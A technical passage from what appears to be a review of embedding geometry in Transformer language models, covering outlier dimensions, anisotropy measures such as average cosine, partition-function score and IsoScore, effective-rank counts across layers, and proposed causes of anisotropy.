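### A few coordinates behind the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined which coordinates produce the high average cosines. The cosine of two vectors u and v is the sum of uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖) over all coordinates i, so each term is one coordinate's contribution. They calculated these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the coordinates that contributed most, recalculated the cosines of the same pairs, and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained (r²).

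| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.485 | 35% | 74% | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.23 |
| BERT | 6 | 0.382 | 79% | 80% | 0.34 |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.30 |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.15 |
| XLNet | 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.02 |
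| word2vec (static) | – | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 0.99 |
| GloVe (static) | – | 0.104 | 11% | 30% | 0.95 |

One to three of 768 coordinates account for most of the average cosine in all four Transformers. Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions; they are also commonly called outlier dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others have a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top five coordinates, the average cosine stayed below 0.25 in every layer of every model, and self-similarity was consistently high, including in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh's near-zero self-similarity for that layer is therefore a poor measure of the other 763 coordinates.

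The average cosine and the r² column measure different problems. A coordinate that is large but almost constant adds roughly the same amount to every cosine. This raises the average, but the other coordinates still determine which pairs are more similar. A large coordinate that varies a lot can determine the ranking of pairs by itself. In BERT's layer 11, removing just the top coordinate lowers r² to 0.05, so ranking word pairs by cosine in that layer mostly reflects one of the 768 coordinates.

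Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is not a global property of the embedding space, but the mean-shift example suggests a more careful interpretation. Each coordinate in that cloud contributes 1/768 of the average cosine. If we rotate the cloud until μ points along one axis, a single coordinate has a mean of 83 and contributes nearly all of the average cosine, although the cloud's shape is unchanged. The table therefore shows that the dominant directions in these models lie close to individual axes. This is an exception to the argument that a Transformer has no special coordinates, but it is not evidence that the rest of the cloud is isotropic.

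They also set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely affected the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. In many layers, the values of these coordinates depend strongly on whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens in the first position have an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

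A simple correction is to standardise the embeddings by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on four datasets of human ratings of how similar or related two words are, with 4,577 word pairs in total. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and correlated the cosines between these averages with the human ratings. Standardising raised the correlation in almost all layers of all four models, except BERT's early layers. With the original vectors, the correlation had dropped in the late layers, which researchers had attributed to those layers specialising in the training task. After standardising, cosines from the late layers matched the human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better.

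Subtracting the mean was enough for most of the models but not for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates also have very high variance. The offset in the mean-shift example therefore explains only part of the anisotropy in these layers. Their covariance is also very uneven, which the average cosine cannot measure.

### The partition-function score

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed a measure that reacts to both the mean and the covariance. For a direction c of length one, they add up an exponential over all word vectors v and compare the smallest and largest results:

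Z(c) = Σ exp(c·v)

I = min Z(c) / max Z(c)

If the vectors favour no direction, Z(c) is the same for every c and I equals 1. A value near 0 indicates anisotropy.

Expanding the exponential shows what the score reacts to. Divided by the number of vectors, Z(c) is approximately

1 + c·μ + ½ · (average of (c·v)²)

The second term is constant only if the mean μ is zero, and the third only if the vectors extend equally far from the origin in all directions. A score of 1 therefore requires a zero mean and equal eigenvalues.

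There is no formula for the best and worst c, so Mu and Viswanath tried only the eigenvectors of VᵀV, where the rows of V are the word vectors. They obtained scores of 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe, both static embeddings. After they subtracted the mean and removed the top two or three principal components, the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.6. *SemPA* (2026) still uses this score and approximation for sentence embeddings from large language models.

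For normally distributed vectors, the average of exp(c·v) is exp(c·μ + half the variance along c), so we can calculate the partition-function score directly. In the mean-shift example, the variance is the same in every direction and the score is exp(−2‖μ‖), or about 10⁻⁷². A large enough mean therefore brings the score close to 0, which indicates strong anisotropy, even when the covariance is isotropic. The score also depends on scale. A centred two-dimensional cloud with variances 1.8 and 0.2 scores exp(−0.8), or 0.45. Doubling every vector lowers the score to 0.04, although the cloud's shape is unchanged.

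### IsoScore

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, define isotropy through the covariance alone, and their score measures how far a cloud is from equal variance in every direction. For a cloud in n dimensions, the steps are as follows, with the results for the four-point cloud used earlier, where n = 2:

1. Rotate the cloud onto its principal components and list the variances along them: (4.5, 0.5).
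2. Rescale this list, treated as a vector, to length √n: (1.41, 0.16).
3. Measure its distance from (1, 1), the list for an isotropic cloud, and divide by the largest possible distance, √(2(n − √n)). The result is the isotropy defect δ, here 0.86.
4. Convert the defect into a number of directions, k = (n − δ²(n − √n))² / n, here 1.22.
5. Rescale k to run from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1), here 0.22.

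Substituting the definition of δ into step 4 shows that k equals the participation ratio, which was 25 / 20.5 for this cloud. IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It doesn't depend on the mean, the overall scale, or which directions hold the variance. The mean-shift cloud scores 1. A cloud that spreads equally in k of n directions and not at all in the others scores (k − 1) / (n − 1), so a flat disc in three dimensions scores 0.5.

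However, a low IsoScore doesn't imply that the embeddings lie in a low-dimensional subspace either. Suppose one of 768 directions holds half the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally. The IsoScore is then 0.004, the same as for a cloud that varies equally in only four directions. A single outlier coordinate can produce such a low score.

IsoScore also needs a large sample. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) introduces IsoScore*, a variant for small batches that mixes the batch's covariance with that of a larger sample. It is differentiable, so it can be used in training. Published IsoScore values are not always comparable, because *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) uses the name IsoScore for a different calculation, which compares the eigenvalues with a uniform distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

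### Six tests of the measures

Rudman and colleagues derived six requirements from their definition and tested the measures on artificial clouds.

| Change to the cloud | Required response | Average cosine | Partition function | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the mean | None | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Multiply the covariance by a constant | None | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Increase the variance along one axis | Fall towards 0 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
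| Rotate the cloud | None | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Spread the variance over more axes | Rise in proportion | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Add isotropic points to a line | Rise gradually to 1 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

IsoScore's perfect result is partly by design, since the requirements and the score come from the same definition. Two of the failures are also weaker evidence against the older measures than they appear. In the second test, the cloud had a fixed mean of 3 in every coordinate, so increasing the covariance made the offset relatively smaller. The average cosine reacted to that offset, as it did in the first test, and would have passed if the cloud had been centred.

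A programming error probably explains why the partition-function score failed the rotation test. The test cloud was centred, with variances 1.8 and 0.2, so the score should be 0.45. Rotation shouldn't change the score, because the eigenvectors turn with the cloud. Rudman and colleagues report 0.445 before rotation, but 0.673 and 0.669 after turning the cloud by 120 and 240 degrees. Reading the eigenvectors from the rows of the computed matrix instead of its columns would give 0.45 before rotation and 0.67 after either turn, matching all three values.

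The average cosine's failures on the third and fifth tests are more serious. It stays near 0 for any centred cloud of this kind, however unevenly the variance is distributed. The cloud from the rotation test has the same nine-to-one ratio of variances as the four-point cloud. Rudman and colleagues subtracted the average cosine from 1, so that a score of 1 means isotropic. The rotation-test cloud scored 0.990 on this scale, but its IsoScore was 0.216.

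They also tested an estimate of intrinsic dimension. It failed the third test because it stayed at 2.0 however far they stretched a two-dimensional cloud. That value is correct for dimension, since a stretched cloud still has two degrees of freedom, but it doesn't measure isotropy.

They calculated IsoScores for real embeddings from every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT on Wikipedia text. All were below 0.18, so these embeddings are anisotropic by the covariance definition too. But the scores did not fall significantly with depth, whereas Ethayarajh found that average cosine rose with depth. In a space of 768 dimensions, a score of 0.18 corresponds to a participation ratio of 139, so embeddings that score below 0.18 could still vary along a fairly large number of directions.

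They also found much lower average cosines than earlier studies and suspected that those studies had sampled too few pairs. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the random error of the average is at most a few hundredths with 1,000 pairs, and Timkey and van Schijndel still found an average of 0.885 in GPT-2's last layer with 500,000 pairs. Differences in which tokens were sampled could matter more, because the first position differs so much from the others.

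### Where the measures disagree

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports several measures for 19 models. Each embedding represents a whole text. Depending on the model, it is the average of the token vectors, the last token's vector or the vector of a special summary token. The last column gives the share of the total variance that comes from the coordinate that varies most.

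| Model | Average cosine | IsoScore | Top coordinate's variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 41% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 0.029 | 8% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.118 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.002 | 15% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.124 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.370 | 0.4% |

RoBERTa is far more anisotropic than Qwen2.5-7B by average cosine, but less anisotropic by IsoScore. The measures disagree because RoBERTa's vectors share a larger offset, which raises average cosine, while Qwen's variance is concentrated in fewer directions, which lowers IsoScore. The IsoScores correspond to participation ratios of about 23 for RoBERTa and 8 for Qwen, so Qwen's longer vectors (3,584 coordinates instead of 768) don't explain the reversal. Parupudi averaged the token vectors for RoBERTa but used the last token for Qwen, so the pooling method may also contribute to the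 differences.

E5-large and BGE-large, two models trained to produce text embeddings, have almost the same IsoScore, but their average cosines are 0.70 and 0.31. E5-large's high average did little harm. Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on seven datasets. The best alternative improved the rank correlation with the datasets' labels by an average of only 0.001 for the ten models without a dominant coordinate, including E5-large, and by 0.055 for the nine models with one. This fits the earlier distinction between an offset, which raises all cosines by a similar amount, and a high-variance coordinate, which can change their order.

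Across all 19 models, the top coordinate's variance share predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.95 (0.91 without GPT-2). The correlation was 0.69 for the average cosine and about 0.55 for IsoScore. The three correlations differed less when Parupudi used ranks instead of values.

Training experiments also show that average cosine similarity and IsoScore can change separately. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) continued training nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families on ten African languages. One version of the training penalized high cosine similarity between token vectors in the last layer. The average cosine fell by between 0.18 and 0.69, but IsoScore changed by at most 0.011, usually downward. Another version rewarded a high IsoScore\*. IsoScore rose by 0.001 to 0.029, while the average cosine changed about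 as little as it did in ordinary training. The changes in IsoScore are harder to interpret because scores for large language models are often so close to zero that even 0.01 can be a large relative change.

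## How many linear directions the whole cloud uses

Researchers have several ways to count the directions in which a cloud of embeddings varies, and for the same cloud these can give results from 1 to nearly 1,000. All of them start from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that component's share of the total variance. These shares are written p₁, p₂, and so on, from largest to smallest.

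### One spectrum, many counts

The linear dimension depends on the chosen cut-off, such as 50%, 90% or 99% of the variance. The participation ratio needs no cut-off, and neither do two other common measures, the stable rank and the effective rank. In terms of the shares, the three are:

stable rank = 1 / p₁

participation ratio = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

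The expression inside the exponential is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal. If a cloud varies equally in k directions and not at all in the others, all three formulas give exactly k. For uneven clouds the results differ, because the stable rank depends only on the largest share, the participation ratio depends mostly on the large ones, and the effective rank gives the small ones more weight. Some authors calculate the effective rank from standard deviations instead of variances, which gives weak directions even more weight, since a direction with a hundredth of another's variance has a tenth of its standard deviation.

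Suppose a cloud has one eigenvalue of 999 and 999 eigenvalues of 1, for a total variance of 1,998.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the top component | 50% |
| Components for 50% of the variance | 1 |
| Stable rank | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 63 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 801 |
| Effective rank, from standard deviations | 927 |
| Components for 99% of the variance | 981 |

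The participation ratio is 1,998² / (999² + 999), or 3.996. Reaching 99% of the variance takes components whose variances sum to at least 1,978.02. The top component contributes 999, so it takes 980 more components to reach that total.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 99% count is how many numbers per vector, here 981, must be stored to compress the vectors and lose at most 1% of the variance. The participation ratio describes how pairs of vectors compare. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) also writes it as Tr(Σ)² / Tr(Σ²), where Σ is the covariance matrix and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For two vectors drawn independently from a centred cloud, Tr(Σ) is the average squared length and Tr(Σ²) is the average squared dot product. In the example, the top direction contributes 99.9% of that average squared dot product.

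The participation ratio cannot exceed 1 / p₁², so if one direction has half the variance, the ratio is at most 4, however many other directions there are. Removing that direction from the example would raise the ratio to 999.

### Component counts across layers

Li and Subramani counted components for the word vectors of 16 models at three cut-offs. The table gives the counts for the first, middle and last layers of eight of them.

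| Model | Width (D) | 50% of variance | 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 123 / 100 / 88 | 461 / 451 / 446 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 37 / 1 / 1 | 402 / 1 / 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 113 / 1 / 118 | 838 / 1 / 914 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184 / 1 / 9 | 835 / 1 / 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 216 / 8 / 11 | 1,129 / 794 / 611 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 391 / 1 / 96 | 1,952 / 1 / 1,925 |
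| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 404 / 310 / 41 | 1,772 / 2,279 / 1,550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 373 / 240 / 35 | 1,722 / 2,051 / 1,119 |

At the 90% cut-off, Pythia drops from 1,952 components to one in the middle layers, then returns almost to its starting number by the end. Llama and OLMo instead need more components in the middle layers than at the start, and BERT hardly changes.

Within one model, whether the middle layers "compress" the embeddings can also depend on the cut-off. Between Llama's first and middle layers, the number of directions needed to explain 50% of the variance falls from 373 to 240, but the number needed for 90% rises from 1,722 to 2,051. The strongest directions account for a larger share of the variance in the middle layers, while the rest is spread over more directions.

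### Counts of one

Embeddings in a middle layer with a count of 1 still vary in more than one direction. Li and Subramani found that the drop to a count of 1 coincides with outlier dimensions. The largest activation (the value of a single coordinate) reaches about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama and OLMo.

A few such vectors are enough to produce a count of 1. Suppose that 1% of the vectors in a 1,536-dimensional cloud have a value of 8,000 in one coordinate, and the rest have 0 there. The variance of that coordinate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 8,000², or 633,600. If each of the other 1,535 coordinates has a standard deviation of 5, their variances total only 38,375. One direction then holds 94% of the variance, although 99% of the vectors spread equally over all the other directions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025)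 supports this account. In six models, the entropy of the spectrum dropped at the same layers where the marker that begins the text had extreme activations, and the paper identifies those activations as the main driver of the drop.

The choice of vectors and formula can therefore change the result greatly. For the middle of GPT-2 Small, Li and Subramani needed one component for 90% of the variance. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, report an effective rank of 656 out of 768 for the same model's middle layer. They excluded vectors with lengths more than five standard deviations from the mean, and they calculated effective rank from standard deviations. The formula alone could account for much of the gap. If one of 768 directions held 95% of the variance and the others shared the rest equally, the effective rank calculated this way would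 still be about 463. Excluding extreme vectors probably explains much of the remaining difference, although the two studies also used different texts.

Architecture doesn't determine the spectrum either. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained nine models of GPT-2 Small's size that differed only in random seed. In the five that trained successfully, the participation ratio fell to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. In the released GPT-2 Small, one component holds at least half of the last layer's variance, so the participation ratio there cannot exceed 4. The comparison is somewhat biased because Oskin screened out runs whose final participation ratio had collapsed.

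Oskin also changed the participation ratio deliberately. When he trained every layer to align its vectors with the directions that the output stage reads, the average ratio in the earlier part of the network fell from about 25 to 14. Perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, and scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range. Inserting a fixed rotation between layers and changing the training penalty roughly doubled the participation ratio at the same quality. At this scale, a model can use noticeably more or fewer dominant directions without affecting its results on these tests.

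### Attention outputs and the residual stream

The embedding at a given layer is a sum of contributions that don't all have the same spectrum. Wang and colleagues collected 10 million vectors each from the attention output, the feed-forward (MLP) output, and the residual stream after the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 60% of the width for attention outputs and about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The table gives their results for the middle layers of other models.

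| Model and text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mostly English | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, mostly English | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mostly English | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mostly English | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
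| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row. The comparison with the residual stream is less consistent. In Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, the residual stream has the lowest effective rank of the three. This can happen because effective rank measures how evenly variance is spread across directions. If earlier layers have added a very large component to the stream, the stream's variance can be spread less evenly than that of the latest output added to it.

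The low effective rank of attention outputs also matters for the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues projected the vectors at one place in the model onto their top n components and measured how much this recovered of the performance lost when the vectors are set to zero. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, recovering 99% of the loss took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. If anything, the test is more lenient towards the residual stream. Setting the stream to zero destroys everything the model has computed so far, so the unrecovered 1% is 1% of a much larger loss.

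Part of the concentration comes from the output projection. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads into one vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix W before adding the result to the residual stream. If Z contains the joined vectors as rows, the attention output is ZW. Its variance along a direction e is

Var(ZWe) = Var(Zv) · ‖We‖², where v = We / ‖We‖

The variance is therefore low if the heads produce little variance along v, or if W shrinks that direction. Shrinking a direction to a tenth of its length reduces its variance a hundredfold. Wang and colleagues found that variance along the strongest directions mainly reflects the variance in Z, whereas W accounts for most of the decline among the weakest. They suggest that different heads write to overlapping subspaces. Llama's 32 heads have 128 dimensions each, so they could fill all 4,096 dimensions of the stream only if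 their subspaces didn't overlap.

The width of a model's attention heads also affects the effective rank of its residual stream. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained 0.6-billion-parameter models with the same attention budget, whose full-attention layers had 16 heads of 128 dimensions, 8 of 256 or 4 of 512. Models with wider heads generally had a higher effective rank, particularly at layers 7 to 19.

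*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the vectors a layer of Llama adds to the residual stream are concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions, which seems to contradict the high ranks for MLP outputs. However, this estimate is based on how much variance the top components explain, which gives weak directions less weight than Wang and colleagues' effective rank does. It also uses only 4,096 tokens per layer, and with so few samples, chance correlations make any cloud look more concentrated than it is. For an isotropic cloud in D dimensions, the participation ratio of n samples is about nD / (n + D), so 4,096 samples in 4,096 dimensions would give about 2,048. This error is negligible for Wang and colleagues, who used 10 million vectors.

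### Queries, keys and values

Attention compares query vectors with key vectors, then averages value vectors. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) measured the stable rank of all three in every layer of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The stable rank was about 0.1% of the maximum possible for queries and keys, and about 0.5% for values.

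These percentages cannot be compared with the 60% for attention outputs, because the two measures are different. In the worked example, the stable rank was 0.2% of the width, but the effective rank from standard deviations was 93%. A stable rank cannot be below 1, so 0.1% is impossible for a single head with 128 dimensions and must refer to several heads together. The queries of all 64 heads have 8,192 dimensions, so 0.1% would be a stable rank of about 8.

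Ramasinghe and colleagues' formula for stable rank also doesn't subtract the mean, so a shared offset can lower the result. For the isotropic cloud in the earlier mean-shift example, the stable rank is 768 if the mean is subtracted and about 1.1 if it isn't.

Other evidence indicates that keys are compressible. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the singular values of each head's queries and keys decay rapidly in Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of Llama 3 8B. The scores that determine attention come from multiplying the query and key matrices. The rank of a product cannot exceed that of either matrix, so low-rank keys are enough to make the scores low-rank. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained models with up to billions of parameters while constraining their keys and values to small, adjustable subspaces. This cut the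 data sent between computers by over 95% without slowing learning. The result shows that models can learn under this constraint, but it does not show that ordinary models already satisfy it.

None of this implies that the embeddings themselves are low-dimensional. The matrices that produce queries and keys can discard directions. Also, one head's keys have at most 128 dimensions in these models, no matter how many the embeddings use.

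### Sensitivity to the input

A network's response to small changes can also have a very low effective rank, but this is a separate property from where its embeddings lie. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. The product of all the layers' Jacobians approximates how a small change to the first layer's input affects the final vector. They calculated the effective rank of this product using its squared singular values in place of the variances above.

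In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. In Gemma 4 E4B, it was 5.9 across 42 layers. Training causes at least part of this concentration. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards. The calculation kept only 512 singular values when combining layers, which capped the effective rank at 512, so the value before training may be an underestimate.

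Llama's embeddings use many more than seven directions. In Li and Subramani's counts for the same model, 90% of the variance takes 2,051 components in the middle layer and 1,119 in the last. This is compatible with the Jacobian result because a Jacobian's rank describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, which can differ from how many directions the outputs use. For example, if a function rounds every coordinate to the nearest whole number, a tiny change to the input almost never changes the output, so the Jacobian is zero nearly everywhere, but the outputs can still spread in every direction. The rank can also be higher than the number of directions used, since a function that returns its input unchanged has a Jacobian of full rank even if all the inputs lie on one line.

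An effective rank of 6.7 means that the network amplifies a few input directions much more than the rest. It could still transmit changes along the others, just as the worked example has an effective rank of 63 but non-zero variance in all 1,000 directions. Fernando and Guitchounts's interpretation that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive to the end of the network is therefore too strong, even as a statement about sensitivity. They also computed each Jacobian for a single token that could attend only to itself, so the result leaves out any influence between tokens.

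## Why trained Transformers become anisotropic

Researchers have traced anisotropy to the training loss, self-attention, word frequency and a few extreme activations. Some of these explanations account for an offset that the vectors share, which raises their average cosine similarity, while others account for variance concentrated in a few directions. The oldest explanation concerns the static embedding table, not the contextual embeddings.

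### Rare tokens and the output table

To predict the next token, a model takes the dot product of its final vector h with each row w of an output table with one row per vocabulary item. Softmax turns these dot products into probabilities. Many models use the same table for input and output, which is called weight tying. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a Transformer with tied tables to translate English into German. Nearly all pairs of rows had a positive cosine similarity, whereas word2vec's vectors spread out around the origin. They called this the representation degeneration problem.

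Their explanation starts from the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token. If p is the probability that the model gives to a row's token, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the rows as follows:

correct token: w → w + η(1 − p)h

every other token: w → w − ηph

A token that is never the correct answer in a batch is therefore only pushed away from the final vectors. Suppose a batch has two final vectors, (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the token has probability p at both. The pushes along the second coordinate cancel, so the token's row moves by −2ηp along the first, against the component that the final vectors share. Most of the vocabulary is absent from any one batch, so most rows move in roughly the same direction.

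Gao and colleagues then analyzed a token that never occurs. If some direction has a negative dot product with every final vector, the loss keeps falling as the token's row moves in that direction, so the best row is infinitely far away. They proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the final vectors (the smallest convex region that contains them) does not contain the origin.

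Layer normalization almost guarantees this condition. It first converts a vector into coordinates zⱼ that sum to zero, and then outputs hⱼ = gⱼzⱼ + bⱼ, where g and b are learned. Dividing by gⱼ and adding up the coordinates gives

Σ hⱼ/gⱼ = Σ bⱼ/gⱼ

The right-hand side is the same for every token, so all final vectors lie on one hyperplane, which does not pass through the origin unless the sum is zero.

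The argument is approximate for tokens that occur only rarely. If the loss on the sentences without such a token curves upward fast enough in every direction, the token's best row lies close to where it would lie if training used only those sentences. Nearly all sentences that lack one rare token also lack another, so the two tokens' rows should end up close together.

*Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) describes anisotropy as a common shift of the embeddings rather than a narrow cone. At each training step, every row of the embedding matrix except the correct token's moves in the same direction, so the rows acquire a shared component over many steps. Subtracting the mean removes this component and leaves the embeddings almost isotropic.

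The update rule doesn't fully explain such a shift, however. At any position, the pushes on the wrong tokens add up to −η(1 − p)h, where p is now the correct token's probability, and this cancels the push on the correct token. Plain gradient descent on a separate output table therefore cannot move the average row. It shifts the many rare tokens one way and the few frequent tokens further the other way. Weight tying can break this balance, because the rows then also receive gradients from their use as inputs. Adam, the usual optimizer for Transformers, can also break it, because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which magnifies the small pushes on rare tokens.

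Gao and colleagues also added a penalty on the average cosine between rows. Their base translation model improved from 27.3 to 28.4 BLEU, a score based on overlap with reference translations. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, the penalty is not enough to prevent degeneration. The improvement is also weak evidence about the cause, since a penalty can spread the rows apart whatever drew them together.

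### Anisotropy without word tokens

Anisotropy also appears in models that process characters or bytes, which should have much less of it if rare tokens were the whole explanation. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports high average cosines in at least one layer of CharacterBERT, CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5. The averages tended to be even higher in the models that use only characters or bytes for both input and prediction. This evidence isn't conclusive, because even a byte vocabulary has 13 entries, out of 256, that cannot appear in valid UTF-8 text.

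Results from speech and image models show that rare text tokens are not necessary for anisotropy and that self-attention is not sufficient for it. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the image Transformers also had high averages in some layers, but ViT had low averages in every layer and MiT was close to isotropic. Most of the convolutional networks were also isotropic, including CvT, which combines convolutions with self-attention.

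Godey and colleagues propose that anisotropy comes from sharp attention, which puts most of its weight on a few tokens. They added the same random vector to all the inputs of an untrained Transformer block, initialized like BERT's. Attention became sharper as they made this vector longer. The average cosine similarity between outputs was also slightly higher than between inputs, whatever the vector's length. They then examined training checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT reproductions. Attention became sharper during training, and in almost every head the average query and the average key came to point in similar or opposite directions, which increased the magnitude of their dot product.

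That last observation explains less than it seems to. We can write each query as q̄ + aᵢ and each key as k̄ + cⱼ, where q̄ and k̄ are the averages. Apart from scaling, the score of key j for query i is

q̄·k̄ + aᵢ·k̄ + q̄·cⱼ + aᵢ·cⱼ

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, and softmax ignores a constant added to all scores. The growing dot product of the averages therefore cannot sharpen attention. The third term can sharpen it, because a large q̄ raises the scores of the same keys for every query. An offset in the queries is useful when every token should attend to the same few positions, but an offset in the keys has no effect on the attention weights. A model could also sharpen its attention without any offset, by enlarging the query matrix. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations and did not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

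They also report that in some models, such as HuBERT and CANINE-c, the length of the mean vector did not correlate with the average cosine across layers, and they conclude that a shared drift doesn't always explain anisotropy. But a high average cosine always implies a shared direction. The length of the mean vector also depends on the lengths of the vectors in each layer, which could hide the relationship.

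### The Pythia models

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found a counterexample in Pythia, EleutherAI's family of decoders with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained with ordinary next-token prediction. In the models with at least 410 million parameters, the output table had a partition-function score of 0.73 to 0.82, compared with a previous high of 0.52 in other models. Subtracting the mean brought the score close to 1. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average cosine of the final contextual embeddings was only 0.14. The partition-function score depends on scale, so it is only a rough basis for comparing models, but here the two measures agree.

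In the middle layers of the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models, however, the average cosine was high, and it dropped sharply only in the last layer and the final layer normalization. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that a single component accounts for 90% of the variance in the middle of Pythia-6.9B. The large Pythia models are therefore close to isotropic in their tables and final outputs, but not in their middle layers. They are strong evidence against the rare-token account as a general law, because that account concerns the output table, but weaker evidence against the self-attention account, which concerns the hidden layers.

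Separate input and output embedding tables are not enough to make a model isotropic, though Machina and Mercer suspect that they are responsible for the isotropy of the large Pythia models. The 70-million and 160-million-parameter Pythia models also have separate tables, but they were the least isotropic of all the models compared. GPT-NeoX-20B has separate tables and a very similar architecture, yet it was clearly less isotropic than the large Pythia models. Whether separate tables help at all remains uncertain, because Machina and Mercer did not train otherwise identical models with and without weight tying.

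The final layer normalization helps explain why Gao and colleagues' condition can hold without causing much anisotropy. Suppose every gain gⱼ is 1 and every bias bⱼ is 0.1. The final vectors then lie on a hyperplane that misses the origin, as the proof requires, but the shared offset makes up only 1% of their squared length. If the vectors are otherwise isotropic, their average cosine is just 0.01. If every bⱼ is 1 instead, the average cosine is 0.5. In the large Pythia models, b was smaller than in any other model, in absolute terms and relative to g. It stayed small during training while g grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, both grew as isotropy declined.

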